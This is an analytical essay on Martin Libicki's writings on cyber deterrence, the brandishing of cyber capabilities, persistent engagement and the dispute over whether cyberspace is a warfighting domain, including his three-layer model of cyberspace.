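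Libicki also thought that repeated attacks would eventually give the attacker away. For example, if each attack had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing the attacker, ten attacks would have about a 65 percent chance of doing so (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A victim can also infer who attacked it from means, motive and opportunity, without proof that would hold up in court. An anxious state surrounded by enemies may act on weaker evidence than a secure state would need.

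The victim might also respond covertly, which could keep the fighting limited. But Libicki warned that each side's secret units would have an interest in hiding what the other side's units did, because exposure would shift influence to the regular armed forces. The damage could then grow unseen, and if the conflict became public, the open confrontation would start from that higher level.

### Brandishing cyberattack capabilities

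Secrecy helps sabotage but hinders deterrence, because a weapon cannot deter adversaries who do not know about it. Nuclear powers can display their strength by testing bombs and parading missiles. In *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities*, a report for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Libicki (2013) asked whether a state could similarly display its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Harris, summarising the report for the trade site ClearanceJobs, wrote that a display has to convey that the state has the capability, that it might use it in particular circumstances, and that the result would do serious harm. The most direct method is to break into the other side's system and leave evidence of the intrusion, in the hope that somebody shows it to the country's leaders.

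Leaving evidence of a break-in on a computer system proves only that the intruder got in. To make the system fail, the intruder also has to know how it works, what depends on it and how its operators will respond. A burglar who leaves a note in a power station's control room has not shown that he can cause a blackout. Such a display also prompts the owner to look for the way in, so the intruder may lose the access that made the threat credible.

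Libicki warned that a display of cyber capability could backfire if its audience misread it. A display also cannot make up for missing parts of deterrence, such as the will to fight or the ability to identify an attacker.

In 2018 Libicki added that displaying cyber capabilities could weaken deterrence. If the United States starts emphasising what its hackers can do, an aggressor that feared an air strike may expect a cyberattack instead. If it fears the cyberattack less, it will be less deterred than before, even though the United States now has one more option.

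Libicki argued that every hostile act has a "just-right" range of reprisals, painful enough to matter but mild enough for the United States to carry out credibly. Cyberattacks seldom fall within that range. They add little to the threat of a major air campaign, and the United States had endorsed a United Nations norm against attacking critical infrastructure in peacetime, which ruled out many of the more painful targets. He saw some promise in reprisals that hurt leaders without hurting the public, although emptying a dictator's foreign bank account might harm the bank more than the dictator.

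Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because leaders considering aggression against the United States tend to be optimists and will assume that an unpredictable weapon will fail. They may also assume that Washington, equally unsure of the effects, will not dare to use it. In the long run, a cyber threat can be no more frightening than the cost of securing the systems it threatens, because a rational state would pay that cost instead. Libicki concluded that the United States should probably brandish cyberattacks only against aggression that itself comes through cyberspace.

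In 2015 President Obama said of American cyber capabilities that "we're still the best at this" and that going on the offensive would cause other countries significant problems. He was vague about what would provoke the United States to use them. Libicki cites the remark as an example of a leader pointing to a capability that others might have overlooked.

### Testimony and reception

Libicki presented his doubts to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in January 2011, using two scenarios about Taiwan in testimony published by RAND. In the first, China blacks out the American Midwest to warn the United States against defending the island. Libicki expected this to fail because it would turn a dispute about Taiwan into a test of whether China could frighten the United States out of Asia, which would give Washington a stronger reason to intervene.

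In the second scenario, China assumes that the United States will intervene and tries to delay it by corrupting the database that schedules the movement of American forces. Libicki thought this made much more sense, because even a few days of confusion might be enough. If no war had started when the attack came, he argued, the American military should first ask whether one was about to. It should then appear unaffected, to discourage an invasion, and only after that repair the damage and, last, turn to retaliation. He told the commission that the threat of strategic cyberwar was "probably overblown".

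Small Wars Journal included the two scenarios in its highlights of the hearing. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published Libicki's paper *Pulling Punches in Cyberspace* in the proceedings of a workshop on deterring cyberattacks. *Pulling Punches in Cyberspace* discussed when a state should hold back and referred readers to his 2009 report. Libicki argued that a reprisal should cause more fear than anger, since fear makes an enemy more cautious and anger makes it fight. That balance is hard to strike when the enemy expects the second blow to be weaker than the first. He also proposed a norm of reversibility, under which a state that encrypts an enemy's data, for example, should hand over the key when the fighting ends.

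Inviting Libicki to speak or sponsoring a RAND study does not mean that anyone took his advice. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, which resembles his advice to try prosecution before reprisal. But prosecutors could have thought of this without a RAND report, and no evidence connects the indictments to his advice.

Military readers discussed *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*. Jeffrey Caton, a retired Army colonel, reviewed it in the Air Force's *Strategic Studies Quarterly* in spring 2011, according to Air University's contents page for the issue. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan later argued that cyber operations are weak tools of coercion, as did Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke, partly because a threatened state can disconnect its networks. Libicki cited both pairs in 2018, while noting that disconnection becomes more expensive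 every year. His citations show that the four scholars agreed with him on important points, but not that he persuaded them.

A long-standing objection is that outsiders cannot see the most important evidence. In the 2009 RAND report, Libicki described "cyberhawks" who thought the damage was much worse than the public knew. They argued that companies hid break-ins to avoid embarrassment, investigators kept quiet, and hostile code might be lying dormant in systems whose owners thought they were safe. Libicki replied that hackers had plainly not cut off power in the United States, and that neither Serbia in 1999 nor Iraq in 2003 had carried out a known cyberattack on the country, though both had strong reasons to try.

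This is good evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but much weaker evidence about espionage and hidden access, which successful intruders try to keep secret. When asked, in effect, whether a Chinese attack would cripple American forces, Libicki told the commission, "I don't know", and doubted that anyone else did.

### Persistent engagement

The most influential challenge to deterrence came from Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, who set it out at length in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). Goldman had worked at US Cyber Command, and Harknett had been a scholar in residence there. In 2018 the command adopted persistent engagement, which means contesting adversaries continuously in cyberspace instead of waiting for attacks and threatening to punish them.

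They agree with Libicki that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for everyday conflict in cyberspace and that access and vulnerabilities do not last. But they think the debate about deterrence concentrates too much on coercion, meaning the use of threats or pain to change another state's decisions. In their account, states mostly gain by exploiting each other's weaknesses directly, for example by stealing companies' designs, which does not require the victim to concede anything.

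Libicki did not count espionage as an attack and thought it unlikely to justify reprisal under any reasonable policy of deterrence. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett argue that many small thefts and intrusions can together shift the balance of power, even if none would justify a reprisal. Their argument is stronger on this point, because a theory built around serious attacks is of little use to a state that is losing power through minor ones.

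Libicki put defence first and considered the best cyberattacks too perishable to use often. Under persistent engagement, the same perishability is a reason to keep operating, since a state that waits will lose its access anyway. Libicki's point that hackers cannot be disarmed only partly weakens the case for this approach, because even brief disruption can be useful. Around the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political propaganda online. The company could recover, but the operation only had to work for a few days. Libicki had recommended cyberattacks for such short, well-timed tasks, although he had wartime military targets in mind.

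Fischerkeller and Harknett differ most sharply from Libicki on restraint. They expect rivals in constant contact to develop a tacit understanding of what is acceptable, which they call agreed competition. Libicki doubted that states could infer each other's intentions that well. If a rival has not disrupted the power grid, it may be holding back, or it may have tried to get in and failed.

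## The argument that cyberspace is not a warfighting domain

In 2012, Libicki argued that cyberspace is not a warfighting domain, meaning a medium like land, sea, air or space in which a military organises itself to fight and seek superiority. An air force has superiority when it can use the sky freely and stop its enemy from doing so, and he thought armed forces were wrong to think of cyberspace in this way. Six years later, US Cyber Command set out persistent engagement in a vision paper titled *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*.

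### How cyberspace became a domain

The word "domain" is fairly new in military use. *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain*, an article in The Strategy Bridge by Air Force officer Michael Kreuzer, traces it to Joint Vision 2020, a Pentagon paper from 2000 that proposed information as a new domain. Until then the services had spoken of "dimensions". Kreuzer found that two decades later, American doctrine defined each of the five domains but not the word "domain".

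The Air Force was the first service to push the idea hard. In 2006 its secretary, Michael Wynne, called cyberspace "a domain in which the Air Force flies and fights", as quoted in RealClearWorld's *Cyber War Threat Is Overblown* (2012). That November the service set up a provisional Air Force Cyber Command. A Pentagon strategy from the same year defined cyberspace as a domain characterised by electronics and the electromagnetic spectrum, which includes radio waves and light.

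Butler (2013), in *Refocusing Cyber Warfare Thought*, explains that advocates included the electromagnetic spectrum in the definition of cyberspace to make it look as physical as land or sea. Defining it by computers alone would have been like defining the sea by its ships. In September 2007 Butler, an Air Force officer, attended a conference where more than 65 specialists learned that the service planned to train network operators and electronic warfare officers in a single pipeline. They asked whether jamming a radar was the same kind of warfare as hacking, and whether an airborne laser now counted as a cyber weapon. Most of their questions went unanswered. In 2008 the Pentagon adopted a new definition based on interdependent computer networks, but it kept the word "domain".

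Ramsey and Colletti (2020), in *Six Myths About Offensive Cyber Operations*, date the formal designation of cyberspace as a domain to 2011. In March of that year, according to Butler, the White House issued guidance to curb public references to cyberspace as a domain equal to the other four, but in July the Pentagon published a strategy that called it a "man-made" domain. NATO followed in 2016.

These decisions changed careers and budgets. In 2010 the Air Force converted its communications officers as a group into cyber officers and began basing their training on computer networks. Kreuzer argues that officials forced cyberspace into the list of domains because domains were the Pentagon's top category and received priority in budgets and procurement. Since land, sea and air each have their own service, the label can also lead people to infer that cyberspace needs one. A military monograph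 written in 2012 and 2013 is titled *The Cyberspace Domain: Path to a New Service*.

### Libicki's objection

Libicki's *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain* (2012), published in an Ohio State University law journal, opens with a mock history of the domains in which land came first, followed by the sea, air, space and cyberspace. Enthusiasts held that cyberspace pervaded the other four, so forces that lost access to it would be crippled everywhere. They therefore saw it as "the one domain to rule them all", in Libicki's parody of Tolkien, and as the new high ground of warfare.

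Libicki starts from the premise, which he thought everyone accepted, that people made cyberspace. He thought this mattered because it makes cyberspace "highly malleable." Its owners, who also defend it, can reshape it in ways that nobody can reshape the sea.

Libicki had already argued in *Conquest in Cyberspace* that an intruder depends on flaws the owner can fix. He put this most bluntly in his 2009 RAND report, writing that "there is, in the end, no forced entry in cyberspace". He added that the same could be said of "no other domain of warfare", so he was using the word "domain" himself at the time, and he was still writing about "the cyber domain" in 2014. He evidently objected less to the word than to what people inferred from it.

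The idea of a high ground is one such inference. Soldiers on a hill can watch and fire on everyone below, and the enemy cannot take the hill away, but an intruder in a network never holds a position that secure.

Butler explained in more detail why the concept of superiority also doesn't carry over to cyberspace. Air forces win control of the sky partly by destroying enemy aircraft and airfields, but in cyberspace the two sides' attackers never meet. Butler added two premises that he credited to Libicki: nobody can disarm hackers, and targets harden after each attack. He concluded that a commander cannot plan a campaign to win cyber superiority, which depends on whether one side built the better force in peacetime. He also doubted that "offensive counter cyberspace", a term in Air Force doctrine modelled on attacks against enemy air forces, meant anything.

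Butler's article is the clearest case of a military writer accepting Libicki's reasoning on this subject. However, Butler cited the 2009 report rather than the domain essay, which had appeared only a few months before his article, and he continued to call cyberspace a domain.

Libicki wanted a "rectification of terms", the Confucian idea that a thing's name should match its nature. His practical advice follows from the malleability of cyberspace. In *Why Cyber War Will Not and Should Not Have Its Grand Strategist* (Libicki 2014), he suggested that militaries isolate important networks from outside signals, build a weapon's instructions into its hardware, or accept new instructions only with a trusted digital signature. Engineers and procurement officers would do this work, whereas a commander who thinks of cyberspace as ground to hold might look for an enemy to fight there instead.

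### No Billy Mitchell for cyberspace

Libicki wrote the 2014 essay in response to people who wanted a great theorist of cyberwar to match those of airpower. After the First World War, the American general Billy Mitchell and the Italian writer Giulio Douhet had argued that aircraft would transform war, and Douhet expected bombing to win wars quickly. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House adviser on homeland security, was among those calling for a cyber equivalent of Mitchell.

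Libicki replied that famous strategists had often done harm. Alfred Thayer Mahan's 1890 book on sea power persuaded governments, especially the German Kaiser, that they needed large battle fleets. The book contributed to an expensive naval race between Germany and Britain. The German fleet sat in port for most of the second half of the First World War, while Germany nearly won the war by using submarines to sink merchant ships, a method Mahan had disdained. Douhet correctly predicted that aircraft would matter, but he also expected bombing to break a country's will quickly, which it did not.

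A few selected cases cannot show that armed forces do better without theories, and Libicki granted that Mitchell had been right about the growing importance of aircraft in battle. His second argument, which does not depend on history, is that cyberattacks can be no more revolutionary than networking itself was. Before the 1960s, militaries had no digital networks to attack. If a military still has older methods to fall back on, the worst a cyberattack can do is return it to that condition. Any defence that works reduces the effect further.

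The obvious objection is that a modern force may have abandoned its older methods. Libicki answered that such a force had either judged the danger to be manageable or underestimated it, and that nobody was likely to underestimate it more than once. But in his own Taiwan scenario, one such mistake could be enough, because a few days of confusion at the start of a war might let China achieve its aim.

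Libicki made a similar argument about economies. He wrote that in the long run hackers could at worst persuade people to give up networking, which would return advanced countries to where they were in 1995, not so far behind 2013. He acknowledged that the gap would widen every year and that some changes might be hard to reverse, both of which make the argument weaker now.

Mitchell could also count on steady progress, because aircraft designers were working against fixed laws of physics. Hackers work against other people, who improve their defences. Libicki cited Apple's iPhone software, which had resisted malware because Apple tightly controlled what could run on it. He argued that nobody could assume attackers would stay ahead, though he did not claim that defenders always would.

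Finally, he argued that a classic text on cyberwar would probably do damage. If it resembled the airpower classics, it would encourage hackers to try to win wars on their own instead of helping other forces. Ambitious officers would then shift from operational attacks, which support troops, ships and aircraft in combat, to strategic ones, which are meant to break a country's will. The two kinds of attack also compete for software flaws. A flaw used to shut down a power company may not be available a month later against an air defence system. Spies want the same flaws and can exploit them quietly for longer.

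Commanders have to make such choices early, since hackers need to be inside a system well before they attack it. NATO did not foresee its 2011 campaign in Libya months ahead, and Libicki cited this as a key reason it did not use cyberattacks on Libyan air defences. He also noted that when Cyber Command announced 13 offensive teams in 2013, it described them as a way to respond to major attacks on the United States, which suggested a strategic purpose.

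### The case for the label

Colin Gray was the best-known strategist to accept cyberspace as a fifth geography of war, but he was not enthusiastic about cyberwar. According to the bookseller Blackwell's synopsis of his *Making Strategic Sense of Cyber Power* (Gray 2013), he concludes that cyber power will be useful mainly in support of joint operations, that attacks will have some success without doing anything close to lethal damage, and that cyberspace, as "a constructed environment", is very much what people choose to make it. Libicki could have agreed with most of that. Gray's example shows that a strategist can call cyberspace a domain without believing that it dominates the others.

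Withers, a squadron leader, made the practical case for treating cyberspace as a domain in *What is the Utility of the Fifth Domain?*, an article in the Royal Air Force's journal. He argued that armed forces need to train cyber specialists and put somebody in command of them, as they did with the first airmen. He quoted Gray's view that organisations devoted to cyberspace would improve "understanding and capability" faster than ones with other priorities. He also thought the spatial language helped specialists explain themselves to other officers. General Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency and the CIA, had called the concept "liberating" for the same sort of planning.

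The benefit is easiest to see in joint planning. A commander might want a power station out of action for two days. Bombs would disable it, but they might also leave civilians without electricity long after the war, which Withers noted had happened in Iraq. After a cyberattack, engineers might be able to restore the power by resetting the software. Someone with authority and technical knowledge has to be present to offer that option and to say how likely it is to fail.

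Libicki's objection does little to weaken the practical case for calling cyberspace a domain, since he did not deny that militaries need hackers, money to pay them and officers to command them. The practical case does not refute his objection either, because a label can attract money and still mislead people about how to spend it. The Air Force made this kind of mistake when it planned to train radar jammers alongside network operators, because its officers were trying to give cyberspace a physical medium of its own. But the damage was reversible, since the Pentagon changed the definition within two years while keeping the label.

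The practical benefits probably do not depend on the label either. Kreuzer pointed out that American special operations forces have their own command, training and equipment, though nobody calls special operations a domain. Withers acknowledged that British doctrine preferred "environment", on the grounds that "domain" implied a dominion that forces would have only briefly. Britain still allocated £650 million to a national cyber security programme in 2010. The remaining case for the label is mostly about Washington politics, since officials there may find it easier to get money for a domain than for a function.

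### Critics, allies and current doctrine

The most direct reply to Libicki's essay was Denning's (2015) *Rethinking the Cyber Domain and Deterrence*, published in the National Defense University's *Joint Force Quarterly*. Denning called him one of the leading thinkers on cyber warfare and quoted his claims that cyberspace is man-made and malleable, but denied that either sets it apart from the other domains. She argued that people made those domains too, since there would be no maritime domain without boats and no air domain without planes. She also argued that cyberspace relies on electromagnetic waves, which obey the laws of nature.

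This misses Libicki's main point, because building a boat does not let its owner change the sea. Her second, better argument is that owners often cannot change cyberspace in practice, because their equipment has to work with everyone else's and replacing it costs money. The internet had been moving to a new version of its basic addressing system for years, but in May 2014 more than 96 percent of traffic to Google still used the old one. Power and water companies ran old software with almost no security and hesitated to update it for fear of breaking something. Military buyers could wait five to ten years for new technology.

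Denning's examples show that Libicki's argument depends much more on what owners could do than on what they usually do, though networks are still less fixed than oceans. TaoSecurity's *Review of Martin Libicki's Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009) had already attacked the claim about forced entry. Libicki had written in the book that it was only a modest exaggeration to call organisations vulnerable "only to the extent they want to be". The reviewer blamed this on his lack of experience in defending networks and thought it dangerous for Air Force leaders to believe him. The reviewer has a point, since some defenders inherit insecure systems and have no budget to replace them.

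Denning kept the label "domain" but shared one of Libicki's worries about what people had inferred from it. She noted that nobody devises a single strategy of "land deterrence", and thought it equally unhelpful to seek a single deterrence strategy for all of cyberspace.

Withers also cited Libicki as an opponent of treating cyberspace as a fifth domain. But he adopted Libicki's term "operational cyberwar" for wartime attacks on military targets, and quoted with apparent approval his view that controlling a foreign country's internet would have modest military value. In 2020, Ramsey and Colletti named Libicki in a bulletin for the American services as one of the experts who had debated cyberspace warfare after the 2011 designation. This is evidence of his reputation, but only weak evidence of whether officers agreed with him.

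Later opponents of calling cyberspace a domain seem to have reached their view independently of Libicki. Kreuzer's 2021 essay does not mention him in its text. Kreuzer argued that domains need fixed physical boundaries, whereas technology keeps redefining cyberspace. He also argued that the label leads towards a separate cyber service, which he opposed. He wanted the Pentagon to treat cyber operations as a function that cuts across the physical domains, much like special operations. Libicki had been wary of that comparison. In 2014 he recalled that Special Operations Command would have looked like the natural home for hacking around 1999, when it was the work of skilled individuals. He was glad the Pentagon had not put it there, because hacking soon became the work of teams building software.

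In *Untying Our Hands*, a thesis at the Joint Forces Staff College, the Marine officer Priechenfried (2017) gave legal reasons for not treating cyberspace as a warfighting domain. Treating cyber operations as a military capability helps to fund them, he wrote, but also subjects them to the domestic and international law that limits military power. He proposed making cyber a separate instrument of national power. His conclusion is compatible with Libicki's, but his reasoning does not depend, as Libicki's does, on malleable networks or defenders' mistakes.

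None of these critics changed official policy. Defense Priorities' *Understanding and countering cyber threats* says American strategy treats cyberspace as a militarised warfighting domain, citing Cyber Command and persistent engagement as evidence. In October 2024, Bobenrieth and Watts's *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* examined newly emerging American concepts for warfighting in cyberspace. The Pentagon does not appear to have dropped the label in 2025 or 2026.

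### The three-layer model

Libicki's description of what cyberspace consists of found more support than his argument that it is not a warfighting domain. His three-layer model, from *Conquest in Cyberspace*, has a physical layer of computers, cables and routers, a syntactic layer of software and protocols that govern how information moves, and a semantic layer in which people find meaning in that information. The book also described a fourth, "pragmatic" layer, which he left out of his 2009 report. A 2012 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* called the three-layer version perhaps the best model available.

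A forged order shows why the layers need separating. Suppose a supply officer receives a message, apparently from headquarters, telling him to send fuel to the wrong depot. The cables are intact and the software delivers the message correctly. The attack succeeds in the semantic layer, when the officer believes what he reads. Repairing the network would not help him, but calling headquarters might. If he ignored the order, the attack would fail even though the attacker had successfully used the network to deliver it.

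Joint Publication 3-12, the American manual on cyberspace operations, also divides cyberspace into three layers. The Heritage Foundation's *National Defense and the Cyber Domain* describes them as the physical network of hardware, the logical network of software and what it displays, and the cyber-persona layer of the people operating in cyberspace. The lower two closely match Libicki's physical and syntactic layers. The top layers differ because the cyber-persona layer concerns who is acting, while Libicki's semantic layer concerns what a message means to its reader. An analyst applying the manual's model to the forged order would focus on whoever is posing as headquarters, while one applying Libicki's would focus on the false instruction, which would be just as harmful if a real but misinformed colonel had sent it.

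Without a citation or a drafter's account, the likeness between the models does not show that Libicki influenced the manual. Network engineers had long separated equipment from the protocols that run on it, so the manual's lower two layers need not have come from him. The semantic layer was his more distinctive contribution, and the manual has a different layer in its place.
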